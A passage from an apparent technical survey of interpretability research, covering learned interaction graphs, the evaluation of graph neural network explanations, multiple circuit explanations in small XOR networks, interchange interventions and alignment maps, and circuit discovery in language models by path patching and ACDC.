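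They also tested springs that appear and disappear. Ordinary NRI infers one fixed graph for the whole sequence, so it unsurprisingly performed at chance. Their own model, DYARI, infers a new graph at regular intervals and did much better. But in the main comparison of five patterns of change, DYARI's forecast error was lowest when the springs changed every four steps, and so was its edge accuracy, at 74%.

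Hidden objects cause a different kind of failure, because an unseen object that pulls on two visible ones is a latent confounder. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, trained NRI on five visible objects while between one and five others were missing from the data. These are the percentages of edges among the visible objects that it got right:

| Hidden objects | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
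|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 58.3 |

Gong and colleagues' method, SIHA, first reconstructs the hidden objects' paths and then infers the edges. It identified 93% of the visible spring connections even with five hidden objects. For charged particles, it found more of the correct edges than NRI. NRI's forecasts were as good or slightly better, so choosing between the two by forecast error would have meant choosing the worse graph.

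SIHA's training data included the true paths of the objects that were later hidden. Engineers can first record such paths for a robot team in a laboratory, but not for an unknown influence on traffic. Gong and colleagues also tested three variants that learned to reconstruct the hidden paths only from errors in forecasting the visible objects, although two still used an NRI model pre-trained on complete recordings. In all three, accuracy on springs stayed at 98% with one hidden object, but dropped to about 73% with two and to 50% with four or five. SIHA's accuracy fell to 77% when there were three more objects than it had been trained to reconstruct.

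### Why simulations work better than traffic

Springs are a favourable case because good forecasts depend on the right edges. When Kipf and colleagues removed the edge types and let all five objects interact in the same way, the squared error 20 steps ahead was about 300 times NRI's. For charged particles it was only 1.3 times NRI's, and NRI found fewer of the correct edges than it did for springs. In the Los Angeles data, using a random graph raised GTS's absolute error by only 4%. Training on forecasts does little to identify edges that hardly affect the forecast.

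NRI's decoder also has the right form for these simulations, in which each object responds to the sum of its interactions with the others and every pair follows the same law. The recordings include every object. The 50,000 training examples have different, randomly drawn connections, so comparing examples with and without a link shows what the link does, much as a randomised experiment would. A city, by contrast, has one road network that rarely changes. Rush hour and weather affect many sensors at once, and neighbouring sensors often show nearly the same speed.

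Varied graphs are helpful but not essential. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, recover a single fixed graph with a model called NOGI. It assumes that each node changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=F(x_i)+\sum_j A_{ji}\,G(x_i,x_j)$$

where $F$ describes what the node does by itself and $G$ describes the effect of a neighbour. NOGI uses neural networks for this rule and a table of non-negative weights for $A$, and it trains everything to forecast, with a penalty on the total edge weight. Because it models change in continuous time, it can treat an effect that passes through an intermediate node as two steps instead of adding a direct edge.

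Sun and colleagues tested NOGI on springs, oscillators, model neurons and gene regulation. With 100 nodes, NOGI's AUROC was at least 0.98 in all eight settings, while MTGNN's was between 0.50 and 0.53. Mutual information, which needs no training, scored 0.90 or higher in four of the eight. On a standard set of 27 simulated brain-scan datasets, NOGI averaged 0.96.

MTGNN stays at chance even on data from which other methods recover the graph almost perfectly, so its graph's lack of correlation with the road map is little evidence about whether traffic data contain the road network. NOGI succeeds on systems that largely fit its equation and have no hidden nodes. This is strong evidence that forecasting can recover a graph when the model has the right form, but traffic doesn't clearly meet that requirement. *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* (2026) also supports matching the model to the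 physics. It reports that its own method found the correct interactions in a lattice system, while substitutes based on NRI, graph attention and a transformer did not.

Real systems seldom come with a known graph, so researchers tend to judge learned edges by whether they make sense. Kipf and colleagues found that the human skeleton was a poor graph for forecasting how a person walks. NRI instead linked one hand mostly to the other limbs, especially the opposite hand. These edges help with forecasting because the limbs move in a coordinated rhythm, even though one hand doesn't move the other. *Beyond Attention* (Alisetti, 2025) describes a learned traffic matrix as interpretable because it aligns with community structure. That matrix is symmetric by design, so it couldn't show the direction of an influence even if every link were real.

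*GARLIC* (2026) learns a graph of time-lagged links between intensive-care measurements. The graph varied with the random seed, so the researchers averaged five runs, then used a language model to judge whether the edges were medically plausible. Averaging removes some of the randomness of training, but it can't remove an error that all the runs share. On Zügner and colleagues' synthetic data, for example, NRI's graphs were stable but wrong. The plausibility check can also miss errors, because two measurements that rise together in sick patients will look plausibly linked even if neither affects the other.

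## Explanations of graph neural networks

The forecasting models in the previous section had to build their own graphs, but other graph neural networks are given one as input. An explanation method then picks out the small subgraph that a prediction supposedly relied on. Researchers usually check this subgraph against the process that generated the labels, which tests whether it matches the world, not whether the model relied on it.

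### Learning a mask over the edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method that many later ones use as a benchmark. It keeps the trained network fixed and gives each edge that can affect the prediction a trainable number $M_{jk}$. A sigmoid turns this number into a weight that scales the edge. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimise

$$-\log P\left(\hat{y}\mid A\odot\sigma(M)\right)+\text{penalties}$$

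Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's own prediction, $A$ is the adjacency matrix of the input graph, and $A\odot\sigma(M)$ is the same graph with its edges weighted by the mask. One penalty keeps the total weight small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The method learns a new mask for every prediction, then drops the edges with low weights.

The first term rewards edges that support the prediction, but an edge can influence a prediction without supporting it. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that when each neighbour adds its own contribution to the score, the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. Suppose three edges contribute 3, 1 and −2. Their total of 2 gives the prediction a probability of 0.88, and dropping the third edge raises that to 0.98. GNNExplainer would leave out the third edge even though the network used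 it, so an edge's absence from the explanation doesn't show that the network ignored it.

### Planted houses

To test GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues planted small patterns (motifs) in larger graphs. The best-known motif is a "house", a square with a triangle on top, which has five nodes and six edges. They attached 80 houses to a random graph of 300 nodes and added random edges as noise. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. They treated the house as the true explanation and scored each method on whether it ranked the house's edges above the others. On four datasets of this type, GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention by 17.1% on average.

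The house determines the label because the researchers assigned the labels that way, but the network may have learned to recognise only part of it. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer network on the same data and gave it fragments of the graph. For the left middle node, the triangle alone or the square alone led to the correct label in nearly all cases, with about as little uncertainty as the whole house. If the network relies on the triangle, a method that returns exactly the triangle correctly explains the network but finds only three of the six "true" edges.

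The usual score, AUROC, also makes the explanations look better than they are, because few of the edges near a node belong to the house. For middle nodes, GNNExplainer had an AUROC of 0.98, but its top six edges included only 51% of the house. Choosing six edges also required knowing the correct answer, since Ying and colleagues had set the size of each explanation to the size of the motif.

Himmelhuber and colleagues then reran the network on the six selected edges. The predicted label, which those edges were meant to explain, changed for 19% of nodes overall and for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house, where the AUROC was also 0.98. PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many predictions, had a similar overall rate of 18%. CF-GNNExplainer's rate was 39%, but it looks for edges whose *removal* changes the prediction, so this test doesn't suit it.

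Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) describes several ways in which a planted motif can be the wrong standard for judging an explanation, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). A network may need only part of the motif, or it may choose one class by default and use only evidence for the other. A trivial rule, such as picking the nearest nodes, may also score well without reflecting how the network made its prediction.

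*DT+GNN* (2022) shows the second problem in a network built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. The network had to distinguish graphs containing a house from graphs containing a cycle. It learned to recognise only houses and treated cycles as "not houses", so no explanation method could have found the cycle in its reasoning. On another benchmark, with six-node cycles attached to a binary tree, it checked for nodes with exactly two neighbours. Most nodes on a cycle have two neighbours, while most nodes in such a tree have one or three, so the network can solve the task without recognising a cycle.

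An explanation can also make the opposite error and find the motif even though the network relies on something else. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built a dataset in which each type of motif could be made to appear mostly with one type of base graph, and trained a biased network on it. A good explanation should have exposed the bias, but PGExplainer gave much the same explanations as for an unbiased network. These matched the motifs closely, so they would have counted as a success on the standard benchmark.

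Some evidence supports the benchmarks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored methods on three of them, both by comparing explanations with the planted motif and by testing how the network's prediction responds to the selected edges. The two rankings of methods were highly correlated. Planted motifs may therefore be adequate for choosing between methods, at least when the network has learned roughly the intended rule. Agreement with a motif is much weaker evidence that a particular explanation is right. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that on some benchmarks, choosing nodes or edges at random is enough to recover the supposed truth.

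### Sufficient and necessary subgraphs

The alternative is to test the subgraph on the network. A subgraph is *sufficient* if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction the same, and *necessary* if changes to the subgraph alter it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, measure both by degrees. Let $p$ be the probability that a random change to the rest of the graph alters the predicted label, and $q$ the probability that a random change to the subgraph does. Then

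$$\text{Suf}=e^{-p},\qquad \text{Nec}=1-e^{-q}$$

and the degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if the subgraph isn't necessary at all.

Take a molecule with two nitro groups and a network that classifies molecules as toxic or safe. Suppose the only change we make to the rest of the graph, or to the subgraph, is to delete it entirely. The scores depend on the network's rule:

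| Network predicts "toxic" if it finds | Explanation | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one nitro group | First group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one nitro group | Both groups | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Two nitro groups | First group | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Two nitro groups | Both groups | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the first row, one group is enough for the prediction, but deleting it changes nothing because the other group remains. In the third row, deleting the first group changes the prediction, but that group can't produce the prediction alone. The result also depends on which changes we test. If we deleted only one group at a time, the explanation in the second row would have a necessity of zero too.

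Azzolin and colleagues use an even simpler rule to prove that an explanation can have zero faithfulness. Under this rule, the network answers "yes" if the graph contains any edge. In a graph with several edges, a single edge is the smallest subgraph that gives the same answer, but its necessity is zero. An explanation would have to include every edge to get a nonzero score.

That zero is harsh if someone only wants to know why the network answered "yes", since one edge is a good reason. But a chemist who wants to make the molecule in the first row safe needs to know about both groups. A complete explanation may be too large to be useful, though.

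### Networks that explain themselves

Some graph networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. This seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful, since the classifier can't use anything outside it.

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) show that, for several such networks, the training loss is lowest when the explanation is the smallest subgraph that produces the same label, provided the network is perfectly accurate and the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices. Such minimal explanations can hide the rule the network uses. For example, a network that checks whether a graph has *any* edge and one that checks whether *every* node has an edge both give a single edge as the explanation for "yes". If a graph fails the second check because of one isolated node, all of its nodes are equally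 good minimal explanations, because any node taken alone is also a graph with an isolated node. A user would expect to see the node that is isolated in the original graph.

Planted motifs are a favourable case for subgraph explanations. If the label depends only on whether a motif is present, the smallest subgraph that gives the label remains sufficient whatever surrounds it, because adding other parts of the graph can't remove the motif. That subgraph may not be necessary, since the graph may contain a second copy of the motif. Success on motifs such as houses and cycles is also little evidence of success on labels that depend on the whole graph.

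A more serious problem is that the extractor receives the whole graph, so it can compute the label itself and encode it in the nodes it selects for the classifier. In an example from *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), the network must predict whether red or blue nodes are more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The extractor can count the colours, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then maps each of these two nodes to the corresponding answer. The network is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions like this one achieve the lowest possible loss in five types of self-explaining network.

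The common check of deleting everything outside the explanation can miss this. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. If we keep only that node, the extractor finds no red or blue nodes, treats the tie like a red majority, and selects green again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation appears sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues propose the *extension sufficiency test* (EST), which puts different parts of the original graph back around the explanation and rejects the explanation if any combination changes the prediction. Here, adding the violet node and the three blue nodes, but no red ones, changes the prediction and reveals that the green node was a code for it.

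They then trained networks in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured short explanations. Some learned useless explanations without anyone encouraging them to. GSAT, SMGNN and DIR in the table are three designs of self-explaining network:

| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | Explanations rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, handwritten digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
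| SMGNN, handwritten digits | 86.8 | 99.5 | The background |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| DIR, film reviews | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common words |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0 | 0.0 | The entire text |

SMGNN gave sensible explanations on one dataset and useless ones on the other, so the network's design alone doesn't determine whether its explanations are useful. The last row shows that EST can't detect when an explanation contains too much. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation. EST can also reject a good explanation if the partial graphs it creates are so unusual that the network makes mistakes on them.

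Another check is to give the network its own explanation, a subgraph, as input. If the subgraph contains everything that mattered, the network should select the same edges again, but often it doesn't. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. An edge's score depends on the states of its two nodes, which depend on their neighbours, so weakening the neighbouring edges changes the score even though the network is the same.

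On a planted-motif dataset, the edges whose scores changed were mostly outside the motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a stable signal for the edges it needs, while the scores of many other edges depend on their surroundings. Under the strongest pressure for short explanations that they tested, SMGNN's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%, and the scores of motif edges also became sensitive to their surroundings.

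The correction lowers an edge's score in proportion to how much that score changes when it is computed again. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 and then 0.4, while another scores 0.7 both times. The first edge's score changed by 0.4, so at a correction strength of 1 it becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48, which is below the second edge's 0.7. The correction requires one extra run of the network and no retraining.

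However, a consistent explanation isn't necessarily faithful. In the graph with more red nodes, the extractor selects the green node, and it selects the green node again when given only that node. The explanation is consistent, but it doesn't show how the network decided.

### Attention over several layers

A graph attention network (GAT) updates each node with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, and computes the weights much as a transformer does. Ying and colleagues used a GAT as a baseline and scored each edge by its average weight across layers. They objected that this score gives an edge the same importance for every node's prediction, although it may matter for one node and not for another.

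*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the averaging is at fault. Its method, GAtt, follows the *computation tree*, which lists every route by which information reaches the target node. Each time an edge appears on a route, GAtt multiplies its weight by the weights of all later steps to the target, then adds up these products.

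Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer network. An edge from node 40 to the target has weight 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. In the second layer, it reaches the target directly and contributes 0.25. In the first layer, its information goes into the target's intermediate state, which the second layer then multiplies by the target's weight on itself, also 0.25. The edge's score is

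$$0.25+0.25\times0.9=0.475$$

The average would be 0.575. The difference can be much larger for distant edges. Suppose an edge from node 70 to node 40 has weight 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, the highest so far. But GAtt gives it only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, because its second-layer message arrives at node 40 too late to reach the target, and its first-layer message has to pass through the edge from node 40 to the target.

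Shin and colleagues tested whether these scores describe the model by weakening one edge's attention at a time and measuring the drop in the network's confidence. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the drop correlated at 0.85 with GAtt's scores and 0.18 with the averages. On the planted houses, GAtt's AUROC was 0.96, versus 0.80 for averaging and 0.89 for GNNExplainer. It scored 0.998 on Faber and colleagues' infection benchmark, where the true explanation is the path from an infected node to the target.

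This is a partial defence of attention. In the text classifiers discussed earlier, an encoder had already mixed the words before attention weighted them. A graph attention network also mixes information, but along known edges with known weights, so GAtt can track the mixing. However, GAtt ignores the content of the messages, so it can still overrate a node that receives a lot of attention but contributes little, the equivalent of an attention sink.

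The results were also much weaker for GATv2, a newer version of the same design. On Cora, GAtt's correlation with the drop in confidence was only 0.10, though it still predicted well which edges would change the predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.96. The test may be partly responsible, because it sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which increases the edge's attention weight if the score was negative.

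### Searching for the causal subgraph

Several methods are designed to find the part of a graph that causes the label. Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, illustrate the need for them with data in which the house determines the label but is often attached to a tree. A network may then learn to recognise the tree, because that is easier, and fail when houses appear elsewhere.

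DIR and causal attention learning (CAL), both from 2022, split each graph into a supposedly causal part and a remainder. They combine the causal part with remainders from other graphs and train the network to give the same label. CAL also trains the network to make uninformative predictions from the remainder alone. The swaps stand in for the changing environments that invariant causal prediction relies on. CIGA, also from 2022, looks for subgraphs that stay similar across graphs of the same class. It assumes that misleading parts vary more within a class than the causal part does.

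None of the three requires labels that say which environment a graph came from, and a small example shows what that costs. Suppose every graph has a motif and a base, either of which may agree with the label. Half the data come from each of two environments, and given the label, the motif and the base vary independently within each environment. The table shows how often each part agrees with the label in two possible worlds:

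| | Motif, environment 1 | Motif, environment 2 | Base, environment 1 | Base, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 90% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| World B | 100% | 80% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The stable part is the motif in world A and the base in world B. But pooling the two environments and discarding the environment labels makes the two worlds' data identical. In both worlds, the motif agrees with the graph's label 90% of the time and the base 82.5%, independently of each other. No method can tell the worlds apart from the pooled graphs and their labels, however much data it has.

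Swapping parts between graphs doesn't reveal which part is causal. Accuracy stays at 90% with any base attached if the method selects the motif as the causal part, and at 82.5% with any motif attached if it selects the base. Both choices look stable, so the method will select the more accurate one, which is correct in world A but not in world B. Comparing the columns would identify the causal part if the environments were labeled. Without labels, the method needs an assumption about which part is more predictive or less variable, and the data can't confirm it.

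The swaps also don't prevent the coded explanations described above. CAL is one of the five designs covered by Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 proof. If the extractor has already encoded the label in a green or violet node, the classifier can recover the label whichever remainder is swapped in. The proof doesn't cover DIR, but DIR is the network that highlighted punctuation in film reviews. Azzolin and colleagues had reduced its explanations from 60% of each graph to 10%, which lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points.

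Behnam and Wang acknowledge that graphs and labels alone aren't enough to identify causal properties, and they consider methods like CAL causality-inspired rather than causal. Their alternative, CXGNN, builds a structural causal model around a chosen node, fits it with neural networks, and calculates the effects of interventions in the fitted model. But it takes the causal structure from the edges of the input graph and represents unmeasured influences as random variables. It doesn't intervene on the system that produced the labels, so the accuracy of the calculated effects depends on whether that assumed structure is right.

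The evaluation of CXGNN measures how exactly it finds the planted motif, which again treats an explanation of the label as an explanation of the prediction. If a network has learned the tree instead of the house, the tree is the correct explanation of its prediction, even though the house explains the label.

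## Circuits in networks small enough to search completely

Two explanations of a network may disagree because nobody searched thoroughly enough. In a tiny network, researchers can rule this out by reading every weight, trying every intervention and checking every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used such networks to test whether a behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation, and found a great many.

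### All the circuits for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute it. This network has 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections. There are 262,144 ways to keep some of them and delete the rest, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Researchers look for mechanisms either by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies.

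The circuit-first strategy began with a search for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. The search found 85. The next step was to describe each circuit in terms of logic gates, by choosing a cut-off for every unit and treating the unit as on above it and off below it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid descriptions, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

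### Two accounts of the same weights

An even smaller network shows how one set of weights can fit two descriptions. Let the inputs be $a$ and $b$, and let

$$h=\text{ReLU}(3-2a-2b),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad y=6-2h-3g$$

The output $y$ is exactly XOR. The units $h$ and $g$ take three values each, so there are two places to put each cut-off:

| Inputs | $h$ | $g$ | $y$ | Low cut-offs (0.5 and 0.5) | High cut-offs (2 and 1.5) |
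|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $h$ on, $g$ off | $h$ on, $g$ off |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both on | both off |
| Both 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $h$ off, $g$ on | $h$ off, $g$ on |

With the low cut-offs, $h$ is a NAND gate (on unless both inputs are 1), $g$ is an OR gate, and the output is on when both units are on. With the high cut-offs, $h$ is a NOR gate (on only if both inputs are 0), $g$ is an AND gate, and the output is on when both units are off. Both accounts give the right answer for every input, but they differ on what each unit detects and how the output combines them. The same conflict appears in Méloux and colleagues' results, where one unit is a NAND gate under one cut-off and a NOR gate under another.

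### Swapping in values from another input

These two accounts fit equally well when the network runs normally. We can tell them apart with an *interchange intervention*, which gives a unit the value it would have on a different input. This is patching, except that we also make the same swap in the proposed algorithm and check whether its output still matches the network's.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, so that $h=1$, $g=1$ and the output is 1. Changing $h$ to 3, its value when both inputs are 0, makes the output −3, which counts as off. In the NAND–OR account, $h$ is on at both values, so the output should have stayed on. In the NOR–AND account, the change switches $h$ from off to on, which should turn the output off, as it does.

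*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{s}(b)=A_{s}(b)\right]$$

$D$ is a set of input pairs. $N_s(b)$ is the network's output on input $b$ after one of its parts is set to the value that part has on input $s$, and $A_s(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs. For swaps of $h$, the NOR–AND account has an IIA of 100%. The NAND–OR account has an IIA of 38%, because it matches the network's output for only six pairs, and in all six the swap leaves $h$ unchanged.

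IIA is a practical measure of *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

$$\tau\left(\text{Run}(L_i)\right)=\text{Run}\left(H_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. So intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

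One variable may correspond to several units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair represents the variable "these two inputs are the same", which neither unit represents alone.

Méloux and colleagues used IIA for the algorithm-first strategy. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that could represent each variable. They found 159 mappings that had an IIA of 100% and used no unnecessary units. The stricter test rules out some accounts, as in the example above, but it still leaves more than one.

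A perfect IIA can also be uninformative. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested several hypotheses about each layer. The hypothesis that a layer holds the sum of all three scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones that evidently still held the numbers separately. If a swap replaces everything the layer holds about the numbers with values from another problem, the network will give that problem's answer whether or not it has added anything yet. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off, since an algorithm with no internal structure is always faithful, and each detail added to it could make it unfaithful.

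### How the number of explanations changes

In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks grew. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks together, perhaps because the tasks compete for the same units and leave fewer spare. Tests on XOR alone may therefore exaggerate the problem of multiple explanations. But the problem isn't limited to logic gates, since they also found 3,209 circuits in a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in language models, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are more common when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

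This ambiguity has a different source from Markov equivalence, in which several causal graphs fit the same observations because nobody has intervened. In the XOR network, researchers know the whole computation graph and can perform any intervention, but it is still unclear which simplified description of the network should count as its mechanism. More experiments can help only if the definition of a good explanation takes their results into account.

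### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The analyses so far matched variables to particular units, but trained networks usually spread information over many units. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and swap values in those coordinates. The map is often a rotation trained to maximize the IIA.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

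1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because every input produces unique activations, the map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may never occur in normal operation. The map can convert this combination into any activation that gives the output the algorithm requires. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so the perfect score gives no information about how the network solves the task.

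Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that break the fifth assumption. On a yes-or-no task about whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, using a proposed algorithm whose only internal variable was the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm's IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size, even though these models could not do the task.

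Rotations did better at distinguishing trained from untrained models. The largest of these Pythia models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, whereas the rotation's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This seems to be a reason to trust rotations, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it formally. Their dilemma is that a simple map may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, while a flexible map can find an algorithm that isn't there.

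Even small departures from a rotation can make the results of swaps misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the step of carrying a one when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Swaps along one of these coordinates changed the tens digit as the algorithm required, so the model seemed to use it for carrying. But when they removed both coordinates, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had combined two directions, one that separates sums with a carry from those without and one that shifts the answer by ten. The swaps alone were clearly not enough to show that the model uses the two coordinates, though the removal doesn't prove that it never does, since other components may have compensated.

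### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict what the network does and help people control it, several explanations can be equally good. Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this view. They compare the theorem about alignment maps to an old objection in the philosophy of mind, made famous by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under a loose enough mapping. They accept that even a contrived map gives researchers control over the network in principle, and they are willing to call this implementation. But they deny that it is always a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general rule for sameness, the child should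 also be able to compare arrows.

This test excludes some of the contrived maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models handle variants of a task. Generalisation is therefore a useful requirement that researchers can check, but it doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since two accounts may generalise equally well. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants to change an output, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what a particular unit represents, because the accounts may differ on that point.

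Some of the competing explanations may be the same one in different words. In the small XOR network, we could call $h$ and $g$ "on" when their values are low instead of high. The NOR–AND account then becomes an OR gate and a NAND gate feeding an AND gate, and its predictions stay the same. Counting these as two explanations overstates the ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Its method compares the internal representations of two networks to estimate whether they share an interpretation, without identifying that interpretation. The method distinguished six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. However, it creates its comparison networks by altering components outside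 the circuit, so it needs a circuit to start from, and more than one circuit may qualify.

A more basic objection to the 85 circuits is that running a circuit with the rest of the network deleted is a weak test. Suppose a network contains two complete copies of an XOR circuit and switches its output on if either copy is on. Each copy passes the test alone, so there are at least two perfect circuits, even though the network clearly works in one way, by running both. A part that contributes nothing can also pass. If one branch computes XOR, a second always cancels it, and a third produces the actual output, the first branch will pass once the second is deleted. The result also depends on how researchers set up the test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of their analytic choices and reports that the evidence for a circuit doesn't hold up under reasonable changes in them.

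The number of sufficient circuits therefore doesn't measure how many mechanisms a network has. Interchange interventions avoid this weakness because they keep the rest of the network running, and they are better evidence that the network uses the part being tested. But the 159 perfect mappings also passed the interchange test, so the objection to deletion can explain only some of the ambiguity.

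## Circuit edges in language models

Language models have too many subgraphs to test them all. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 32,500 edges in its computation graph, and so $2^{32{,}500}$ subgraphs. Researchers instead test edges one at a time or estimate their importance, and the circuit they find depends partly on how they search.

### Testing a single edge

The standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the earlier sentence, Mary and John go to the store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild", which described the first IOI circuit, reports that some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect that John appears twice, others pass this information on, and "name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output.

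Each component of a transformer reads a running sum called the *residual stream* and adds its output to it. Any component can therefore affect any later one directly, so the graph has an edge for each such pair. If the later component is an attention head, the pair has three edges instead, one each for the head's queries, keys and values.

*Path patching* tests whether a receiver $r$ uses what it gets directly from a sender $s$. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a changed one, for example with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer. They then recompute the receiver from the input

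$$x_r-o_s+o_s'$$

where $x_r$ is what the receiver read in the original run, and $o_s$ and $o_s'$ are the sender's outputs on the original and changed sentences. Everything else that reaches the receiver stays the same, and the rest of the model runs on from there. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the softmax. If it shrinks, the model was using that edge.

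ACDC, an automated method from 2023, applies this kind of test to the whole graph. It works backwards from the output and removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e})-\text{KL}(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{C})<\tau$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of next-word probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are the same. Each removal raises the divergence by less than the threshold $\tau$, but the increases add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the threshold for the model Pythia-410M was 0.00025, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.29.

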